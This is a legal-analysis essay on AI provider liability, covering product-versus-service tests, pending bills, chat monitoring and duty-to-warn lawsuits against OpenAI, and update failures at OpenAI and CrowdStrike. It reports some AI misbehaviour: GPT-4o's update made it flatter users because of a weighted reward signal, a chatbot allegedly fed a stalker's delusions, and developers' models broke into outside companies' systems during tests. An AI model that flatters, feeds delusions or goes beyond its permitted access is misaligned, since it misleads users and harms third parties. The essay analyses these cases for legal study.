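The courts have been deciding whether a chatbot's output is enough like a physical product without explaining why being physical should matter. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, offers an explanation in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). Geistfeld argues that tangibility stands in for two conditions:

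1. A court can judge the item's safety from its condition or performance, without asking whether the provider behaved reasonably.
2. The item can pass from one holder to the next through a chain of commerce.

A kettle meets both conditions. If it shocks its owner, a court doesn't need to ask how careful the manufacturer was. A surgeon's operation meets neither, because patients sometimes die even after excellent surgery, so a court has to ask what the surgeon did.

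Geistfeld thinks that commercially distributed AI ordinarily meets the second condition. The first is harder because everything a chatbot produces is information. Some information depends on the provider's judgment, and nobody can assess its quality separately from that judgment. Other information is factual, so it is either true or false. A business that sells factual information implicitly promises that it is true, much as the seller of a kettle implicitly promises that it is reasonably safe. An AI output is like a product when its safety depends on an implied promise of this kind that a court can check without examining the provider's conduct.

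A companion chatbot marketed to teenagers carries an implied promise that talking to it will be reasonably safe for them. Geistfeld would treat its conversations as a product because a court can read them as a whole and decide whether they were as safe as promised. A short story by an AI system carries no promise that its contents are true, so it works like a service, and a reader harmed by it would have to prove negligence.

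The test also gives sensible results outside Geistfeld's two examples. If a chatbot invents a court decision, as ChatGPT has done in several real cases, a court can establish that the decision does not exist without learning anything about OpenAI. But advice on whether reopening a lawsuit is worth the trouble involves judgment. One answer to someone like Dela Torre could contain both kinds of statement, so a court might have to classify it sentence by sentence.

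Companion apps are a harder case than the abstract suggests, because many of them produce fiction too. A Character.AI user talks to an invented character and usually knows it. Whether the conversation counts as a product then depends on what the company implied in its marketing. A developer might try to avoid product liability by advertising its companion as interactive fiction for adults, but that defense would be hard to sustain if the developer's own records showed that many users were 14.

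Whether a chatbot is "reasonably safe" also depends partly on the provider's conduct. A chatbot that talks to millions of people will handle some crises badly. To decide how many failures are too many, a court will probably want to know what better training could have achieved, which is close to asking what a reasonable developer would have done. Geistfeld partly accepts this, since the article treats the two labels as different ways of enforcing a single duty to supply reasonably safe things. On this view, a developer that wins the argument about labels should still expect to owe that duty.

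### Bills that would settle the question

Legislatures could decide the matter without waiting for the courts. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would classify chatbots as consumer products. According to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026), providers would have a duty to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users, and could be liable even if they took all reasonable care in design and distribution. The bill covers companion, customer service and general-purpose chatbots, and it applies to both developers and businesses that make a chatbot available.

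Three advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote the model bill on which A5607 is based. One of them, the Consumer Federation of America, argues that companies have released chatbots with little oversight or transparency, and that such a bill would protect everyone who uses them. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, thinks product rules make it clear who is responsible. Barnes also expects companies to build to the strictest state's standard "rather than run fifty versions", in which case one state's law could improve chatbots everywhere.

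There are also good reasons to hesitate about the bill. Its duty to ensure that no injury occurs could, if courts read it literally, make a provider pay even when its chatbot worked as well as anyone could expect, whereas ordinary product liability requires a defect. That would increase the pressure Ramakrishnan describes to withhold useful medical advice. The bill would also place the same duty on a dentist's office that adds a chatbot to its website as on the company that trained the model, which the dentist cannot retrain. The dentist could negotiate for the developer to cover such claims, but has little bargaining power.

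To protect privacy, A5607 would also generally limit the retention of chat logs to two years, which might make some claims harder to prove. People injured as children can often sue many years later, and by then the provider may have deleted the conversation.

A committee approved the bill on 19 October 2026 with five votes in favor, one against and one abstention or absence. On 17 November it was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and it still needed votes in both chambers and the governor's decision. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, is closer to a negligence standard. It would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct, but would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts.

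Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the federal AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A national rule would stop developers from arguing in one state after another that hosting makes their software a service, but courts would still have to decide what counts as a defect in a system that answers every user differently, so much of the uncertainty would remain. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

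### What retained control changes

A developer's continuing control of a chatbot does little to determine whether it is classed as a product or a service. The result in *Garcia* depended on whether the claims concerned design, and the result under Geistfeld's test depends on what promise is implicit in the output. Neither result would obviously change if the user ran the same model at home. A developer can still argue that a hosted model cannot be a product because it never passes into anyone's hands. The truck-leasing cases counter this argument, because the New Jersey court treated Hertz's continuing control of its truck as a reason to impose strict liability.

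Control matters much more to the standard of care. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations. The flaw was there at launch, a court would call it a defect, and it causes an expected $4 million of harm a year (all figures here are invented). A fix would cut that to $1 million if every user had it. If the company hosts the model, it can fix it for $200,000. If it has sold copies, finding the owners and persuading them to install the fix would cost $2 million, and only a fifth would install it.

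| | Sold copies | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Yearly harm the fix prevents | $600,000 | $3 million |
| Would a careful company make it? | No | Yes |
| Yearly harm left if the company is careful | $4 million | $1 million |
| What a careful company pays under negligence | $0 | $0 |
| What a careful company pays under strict liability | $4 million | $1 million |

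The product-or-service label determines who bears $4 million of harm for sold copies but only $1 million for the hosted model, because a negligence rule already requires the company to prevent the other $3 million. The label doesn't affect the hosted provider's decision about the fix, since under either rule it owes $3 million more if it does nothing. Calling hosted AI a service would therefore leave some victims without compensation, but it need not make the provider much less careful about faults it can cheaply repair.

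A recent verdict suggests that juries will apply negligence to systems that a company keeps running. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. OpenAI's response to a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University also focuses on conduct. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told the court it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. What a provider could see is central to negligence arguments like these.

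The calculation assumes that victims can prove the fix was available and the company skipped it. When the company keeps control of the model, victims have more trouble proving this without its help. An engineer who suspects a kettle is defective can buy another one and take it apart. A family whose son talked to a hosted chatbot may have his record of the conversations, but they cannot examine the model, and the developer may have replaced that version before they find a lawyer. It is also difficult to identify the part of the design that should have been different, because nobody can say precisely why a generative model produced particular words. National Law Review illustrates this problem with a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

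The developer can overcome much of that difficulty by running the old version and a safer one on the same conversations and comparing the results. It may have done so before release. Plaintiffs can obtain such evidence through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, but the process takes time and money. The lawyers in San Francisco expected to need terabytes of records and to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts for their first eight cases. Under a strict liability rule, they would have to argue less about what OpenAI knew, but they would still need much of the same material to show that ChatGPT's design caused the deaths.

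## What a provider must do about what it sees

The records that plaintiffs want from OpenAI may show both flaws in ChatGPT's design and that the company noticed a particular user becoming dangerous, sometimes months before anyone got hurt. A provider that hosts its model can often learn this about a customer, while a company that ships copies almost never does. Courts in California now have to decide what a provider owes to the people such a customer might harm.

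### How noticing turns into evidence

Every message to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can keep a copy. OpenAI retained "tens of billions" of chat logs in the ordinary course of business, according to National Law Review. Programs called classifiers score text for signs of danger and pick out a small fraction of conversations. Employees read some of those and decide whether to suspend the account or call the police. OpenAI described a procedure much like this in August 2025 and said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

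Each step can protect people, but it also leaves a record that an injured person's lawyer can use:

| What the provider did | What the injured person can argue | What the provider can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the conversation | The warning signs were there to find | Nobody had read it |
| Flagged it automatically | The company's own system detected the danger | A score is not knowledge, and most flags are false alarms |
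| Had an employee review it | Somebody at the company knew | The employee made a reasonable judgment |
| Suspended the account | The company thought the user was dangerous | It took a sensible precaution |
| Restored the account | The company gave the tool back to a dangerous user | It corrected a mistake |

The parents' complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in their son's conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company never cut a conversation short or alerted anyone. OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

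A single flag proves little, because a novelist writing about suicide could trigger one too. Hundreds of flags on one account are harder to dismiss, although they could all have the same innocent cause. A jury may have to decide how many flags should lead a careful company to have someone read the conversation.

### Doe v. OpenAI

In another case, an employee allegedly did look. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April for a woman suing as Jane Doe, alleges that after months of talking to GPT-4o, her ex-boyfriend believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He also allegedly had the model write dozens of reports on Doe styled as psychological assessments, one of which gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%, and sent the reports to her family, friends and clients.

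By mid-November 2025, the complaint alleges, OpenAI had received three warnings:

1. On 28 August, its automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and OpenAI shut his account. It rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account a day later and apologized.
2. Over the next few days he wrote to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team to complain about his subscription. One email linked to a report that gave Doe's full name, and another described the situation as "a matter of life or death".
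3. On 13 November, Doe reported him by name as her stalker. A support employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more.

The threats got worse. On New Year's Eve the man used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that Doe might be dead, and sent it to her and her family. In January police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with making bomb threats and with assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April 2026 it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility. Doe sued the next day.

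Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked the court to make OpenAI keep the man off ChatGPT, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn the police and any other targets, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI had agreed to suspend the account but had not committed to warning anyone. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs within four days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The press does not seem to have reported what the court decided in May.

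### Lending to the wrong person

Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment. The standard example is an owner who lends a car to a drunk friend. The friend causes the crash, but the owner was careless in handing over the keys.

As Smith pointed out, this claim depends on a continuing power to permit or forbid the use, so it suits a supplier that can take back what it supplied. A hosted provider supplies its system again each time the user logs in. What OpenAI learned in November therefore bears on a choice it was still making that month. The complaint relies on OpenAI's power to suspend, restrict and restore accounts. The reinstatement helps Doe even more, because OpenAI had already cut off the user's access and then chose to restore it.

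The comparison is weaker on the kind of harm involved. A drunk driver does the kind of damage that the lender should have feared, but OpenAI's August flag concerned mass-casualty weapons, while Doe suffered stalking and defamation. Her own report and the email linking to an assessment of her are much better evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger to her.

It is also unclear what the employee who restored the account could have seen. The complaint says the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But the screenshot showing those titles dates from late September, almost a month after the account was restored, and the complaint elsewhere cites them as evidence that things had got worse by then. The second title may not be about violence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) suggests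 it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives the fetus of oxygen, and a file name quoted in the complaint, "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea", supports that reading. A reviewer working through a queue of flagged accounts could misread such a title, as the lawyers may have done even with months of correspondence.

Causation will also be hard to prove. Doe told OpenAI in November that the harassment had gone on for seven months, so it began well before the flag. A permanent ban in August could have prevented only what came later. The man could have left threatening voicemails without ChatGPT, but he probably needed it to produce so many official-looking reports so quickly.

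A provider can't withdraw access to its system as completely as an owner can take back a car, because a banned user can sign up again under another email address or go to a competitor.

### Tumbler Ridge

In the most serious case so far, a banned user returned. According to the authorities, in February 2026 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's automated systems had allegedly flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025. OpenAI deactivated the account, but she opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

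OpenAI considered telling the police in 2025 but did not, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Its stated policy is to notify them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so it presumably decided that the user's conversations did not meet this standard.

The plaintiffs, however, allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. The complaints make this allegation "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs don't yet have direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that neither the department nor its head played any part in the decision. The dispute matters because trained reviewers can misjudge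 a threat without being negligent, but a jury would be much less forgiving if executives had rejected the reviewers' advice to protect the company's image.

Seven families sued OpenAI in San Francisco's federal court in April. Their suits allege negligence, a dangerously defective product, and aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more people sued on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blames the new suits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that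 any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. In a 26 February letter to the Canadian government, which Doe's lawyers quote, OpenAI promised to strengthen its procedure for police referrals, set up direct contacts with police, and do more to stop people from evading its safeguards. Doe's lawyers argued that they were asking OpenAI to do only what it had already promised Canada.

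### What a therapist owes a stranger

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's violence. There are two main exceptions. A defendant may have a duty if it helped create the danger, or if it has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim.

Doe's lawyers rely on the first exception. They cite a California rule against exposing someone to an unreasonable risk from another person's foreseeable conduct, and argue that OpenAI did this by designing a model that fed the man's delusions and then restoring his access. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also blame ChatGPT's design, but their claim that OpenAI should have called the police fits the second exception better.

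The leading case on that exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

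The Supreme Court of California ruled in 1976 that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient seriously threatens someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or doing something else. Knowing about the threat did not by itself create a duty. The court dismissed the claim that the campus police should have warned Tarasoff, the victim, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, the patient.

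A chatbot provider resembles the psychologist in one important way, since a user may tell the chatbot something that nobody else knows. But a therapist has training and talks to the patient in person, while a provider's reviewer reads a stranger's messages on a screen. Chatbot reviewing is also not an established profession with standards a court could apply. Doe tries to strengthen the comparison by alleging in the complaint that ChatGPT acted as the man's "de facto psychologist", as part of a claim that OpenAI practised psychology without a license. If a court accepted that, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it was just a bystander.

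A duty to warn also depends on whether the victim can be identified. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighborhood, and he did so within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the threat did not identify a particular victim. On this reasoning, Doe has a better claim to a warning than the Tumbler Ridge families, unless the shooter's conversations identified the school or the people in it. If OpenAI gets the families' cases moved to British Columbia, neither decision will bind the Canadian judges.

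### The case against a duty to report

Planned attacks are rare, so even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms, but also mistakenly dismiss 10% of the correct flags. The police receive 1,081 reports, of which 81 identify someone planning an attack.

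Many people would accept 13 police visits to find one user planning a deadly attack. But if only ten users are planning one, the same system finds about eight of them and sends the police to 1,000 innocent people, some of them mentally ill and likely to be frightened by armed officers.

The provider also has an incentive to err toward reporting, because it could owe large damages for a missed attack, while a false report mostly harms the innocent user. Suppose that fear of lawsuits makes the reviewers forward every real alarm and 10% of the false ones. The police would then receive reports on nine more attackers and 9,000 more innocent people. The extra reports may still be worthwhile, but fear of lawsuits would lead the provider to make them even if they were not.

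OpenAI can ban a user whenever it likes, but a court order requiring a ban is government action, so it also raises a free speech problem. OpenAI's lawyers cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the man in Doe's case was not a party and had no chance to object, and asks whether a court could similarly cut somebody off from Gmail. It accepts that an emergency order may sometimes be justified, especially when a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously ill.

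OpenAI has also raised free speech as a defense in a damages suit over the shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the victim's widow argues the defense fails because she is suing over OpenAI's own conduct.

A duty to act on conversations also requires the provider to keep them and let employees read them. Once the logs exist, people with no interest in safety can ask for them. In a copyright case brought by publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chat logs with the users' identities removed. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the users and that removing names may not keep the chats private.

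People who expect a chatbot to report them may stop confiding in it. That could be dangerous if a conversation would have calmed them down or led them to see a doctor. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so deterring even a small share of them would affect many people.

Justice Clark made the same objection in dissent in *Tarasoff*, predicting that patients would avoid treatment and that violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). He compared American states before and after they adopted such rules, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so the figure is far from certain. It also concerns therapists, who can treat a violent patient,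 whereas GPT-4o seems to have made Doe's stalker worse, so he might have been better off not talking to it.

### Rewarding the provider that does not look

OpenAI's position in the two shooting cases shows why a duty based on knowledge can discourage providers from monitoring their users. In the Florida State case, OpenAI's defense is that it could not have known the gunman's plan. That defense is hard to use for Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's own system had flagged the shooter and its staff had debated what to do. A provider with no such system could always use the Florida State defense. The same problem appears in the earlier numerical example, where keeping logs doubled a provider's chance of having to pay.

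Negligent entrustment is particularly likely to discourage providers from checking their users. In *Osborn v. Hertz* (1988), a California appeals court held that a rental company need not investigate the driving record of a sober customer with a valid license. If courts treat chatbots the same way, a provider that runs no checks on its users will be safer from this claim than one that does. Doe seeks to hold OpenAI to a stricter standard, alleging that it "knew or should have known" of the danger and failed to investigate properly.

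Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should not police themselves and that the law should require them to report violent threats. A reporting requirement would cover only the threats a company noticed, so the law would also have to set minimum standards for monitoring, which would strengthen the privacy objection.

A duty to investigate credible reports from victims avoids many of these objections. When Doe wrote to OpenAI in November, it only had to look at one account, which it had already suspended once, rather than scan millions of conversations to find her stalker. Turning off its classifiers would not have let it avoid her warning. A stalker could abuse this process by reporting the victim, so the provider would have to check each claim before acting on it. But if courts impose any duty on providers, this seems the best place to start,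 and it is the part of Doe's case that the objections weaken least.

### When the developer is also the user

In 2026, several developers' models broke into other companies' systems during tests. An OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had breached three companies during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The developer owned and operated the model and gave it the task, so no customer could share the blame.

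Existing law still fits these incidents awkwardly. According to Techdirt, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt's writer thinks the hard part is working out which person. That should be easier when one company fills every role. But the law punishes intentional access, and an engineer who misconfigures a test doesn't intend to break into anything. Strict product liability also fits poorly, because a developer testing its own model hasn't sold anything. That leaves negligence, where courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses such as the cost of investigating a break-in.

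State officials are already trying other legal approaches. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and that Iowa included a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of US senators wants to go further, with civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models when someone misuses them. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. A developer testing its own model would be both maker and user, so it could not shift responsibility to someone in the other role. It might still argue that a failed safety test is not "misuse", and a law aimed at these incidents would have to specify whether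 it is. Criminal liability could matter most for disasters whose damages exceed what the developer is worth, because executives could still go to prison if the company went bankrupt.

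## Updates pushed to every customer at once

A provider that hosts a model can correct a fault for every customer with one change, but it can also introduce a fault that way. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI could undo the update about as easily as it had made it. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, could not so easily undo a July 2024 update that crashed millions of Windows computers.

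### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates a model partly by having it answer prompts, rating the answers with scoring rules called reward signals, and training the model to give highly rated answers more often. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

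An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. The main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users score the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

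The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI then put the combined model through several kinds of review:

- Automated tests of ability and behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide.
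- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares the results with the old one, users seemed to like it.

OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

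The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery even though it is a flaw. The test therefore failed, and running it on more people would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or flaws in personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B test results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

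Restoring the old version did not make GPT-4o safe. The Raines' son died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, and his parents blame the version he was using. A provider can quickly remove faults introduced by the latest update by restoring the previous version, but any faults already in that version will remain.

### The file that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' own computers. Between new versions, CrowdStrike sends it small files with instructions for recognizing the latest attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between Falcon's program, which supplied 20 pieces of information for a certain kind of check, and the definition of that check, which listed 21.

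The mismatch did no harm for about five months, because every instruction in use accepted anything in the 21st place. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an instruction that required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st item that did not exist. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such files had passed this one because the checker was also written for 21 items.

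New versions of the Falcon program go through Microsoft's extensive testing scheme, but individual instruction files do not, because they count as data rather than code. A hosted model's system prompt is also only text, so OpenAI could use it to limit a fault in ChatGPT's behavior late on a Sunday night. A change made this way could introduce a fault just as quickly.

The bad file spread for two hours at most, judging by CrowdStrike's *How To Identify Hosts Possibly Impacted By Windows Crashes* (2024), which told customers to look for machines online between 04:00 and 06:00 UTC. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, machines still unaffected by then were no longer at risk. By then the file had reached about 8.5 million computers. GeekWire reports Microsoft's estimate that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, though many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

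Withdrawing the file did little for those computers. Falcon starts before ordinary programs so that it can catch attackers who do the same. An affected machine could therefore crash again before downloading a corrected file. The fix was to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations to be back online.

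CrowdStrike had sent the repair through the software that the fault had disabled. OpenAI avoided this problem because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and the flattering model did not disable them. Faults can spread quickly through either a hosted service or updates to customers' machines, but only hosting reliably speeds up their removal too.

### What staged release can catch

CrowdStrike's main change was to release these files in stages instead of to everyone at once. A new file now goes to a small test group, then to successively larger ones. CrowdStrike watches the data from each group for a while before moving to the next, and can withdraw the file if problems appear. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reported on 6 August that the extra stages were in place. Customers also gained more control over where and when the files arrive.

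Staging works best for faults that show up quickly. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers and releases an update to 1% of them, then 10%, then everyone. The table compares three schedules in millions of customer-days (one customer affected for one day), assuming the provider can reverse the update as soon as it notices a fault. The last row covers a fault-free update that protects customers against a known attack.

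| | Everyone at once | One day per stage | One week per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to a crash noticed within an hour | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Exposure to a fault noticed after five days | 50 | 31.1 | 0.5 |
| Time without protection while a good update is staged | 0 | 18.9 | 132.3 |

Releasing an update in short stages prevents 99% of the harm from a crash but only 38% of the harm from the slower fault. Long stages catch both faults but leave most customers open to attack for two weeks. Security companies therefore have a good reason to release updates quickly, which is presumably why CrowdStrike had not staged these files before, but changes to a chatbot's personality are rarely as urgent.

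A staged rollout can miss rare harm even when its stages are long. If an update seriously hurts one user in a million each day, there is about a 50% chance that a first group of 100,000 people will have no cases in a week. The provider also has to measure the right thing, as OpenAI's A/B test showed.

Three other safeguards deal with different problems. Rollback restores the previous version. Version pinning lets a customer stay on a fixed version until it chooses to move. Notice means telling customers about a change before it happens.

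| Safeguard | What it protects against | ChatGPT, 2025 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Faults that soon show up in a small group | Little help, because the small group liked the flaw | Would have confined the crash to the first group |
| Rollback | Faults that are new in the latest version | Worked within about a day | Too late for machines that had crashed |
| Version pinning | Unexpected changes to a system the customer has already tested | Could have protected a user who stayed on the old version | Would have helped if it had covered instruction files |
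| Notice | Customers mistaking a change in the system for something else | Would have told users why the tone had changed | Little help without a way to refuse the file |

Pinning a model version matters most to businesses. A clinic that has tested a model on its own forms needs to know that the same model will be reading them next month, and AI providers commonly offer dated versions to customers who build applications. But a pinned customer also keeps the old version's faults, and the provider has to monitor each additional pinned version. Pinning could also complicate liability in the EU, because a provider might argue that a customer who stays on an old version has refused the safety update.

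### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights after the crash and says it lost over $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, and its complaint listed nine counts, including breach of contract, strict product liability, gross negligence and computer trespass (Delta Air Lines, 2024).

Delta's contract with CrowdStrike, signed in June 2022, excludes indirect losses and includes a liability cap, which limits how much either side can recover from the other. CrowdStrike's lawyer says the cap restricts any award to "single-digit millions", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025). If that is right, CrowdStrike would pay less than 2% of Delta's claimed loss, although it alone wrote, checked and sent the file.

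Delta has tried to get around the cap by alleging gross negligence, which is carelessness so extreme that it approaches recklessness. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that proof of gross negligence would override the cap. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the claim proceed. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that she pointed to Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. She also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". The exception gives a supplier a reason to take the easiest and most obvious precautions, since omitting them might look reckless, but much less reason to take difficult ones.

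The trespass claim also survived. Delta alleges that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers anyway. If Delta wins, vendors could be liable for updating the computers of customers who have refused updates. The theory would be hard to use against a company that hosts an AI model, because the company changes only its own computers.

Press reports differ on how much of Delta's case the ruling removed. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge threw out the product liability and deceptive practices claims, but CRN says Delta had already withdrawn them. The judge dismissed the part of the fraud claim about statements made before the 2022 contract and let the rest proceed. She was also not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, which normally leaves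 purely financial losses between businesses to their contract. Delta could therefore prove gross negligence and still have to argue over how much it can collect. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike filed its quarterly report in June 2026.

Delta took much longer to recover than its rivals, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame its outdated systems. Fortune (2024) reports that the US Department of Transportation opened an investigation into the delay. In the notation of the earlier model, CrowdStrike controlled *p*, the chance of a crash, and Delta controlled part of *H*, its size. The cap therefore has some merit, because Delta would have less reason to keep good backups if CrowdStrike had to pay for everything. But a cap below 2% leaves CrowdStrike with almost no contractual reason to reduce *p*.

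CrowdStrike has spent a large sum on the outage, mostly without being ordered to by a court. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* lists outage expenses of $60.1 million in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next, after insurance. Another $18.1 million followed in the three months to April 2026, bringing the total to about $196 million. That is still well under half of what one customer says it lost, and CrowdStrike's sales soon recovered.

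### Customers agreed to the terms, and strangers did not

Passengers stranded by the CrowdStrike outage had no contract with the company, so its liability cap did not bind them. They sued for negligence and public nuisance, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) dismissed their case in June 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* explains that a federal law deregulating the airlines blocks state claims of this kind against an airline, and Judge Robert Pitman held that it also protected the airlines' software supplier. An appeals court agreed in May 2026. *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the passengers then asked all of that court's judges to reconsider.

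Judge Pitman reasoned that liability would give security vendors "an incentive to change their practices" for airlines and to charge them more. Liability is generally supposed to create such incentives, but he saw them as a reason to reject the claims, because creating them here would amount to regulating airlines through state law.

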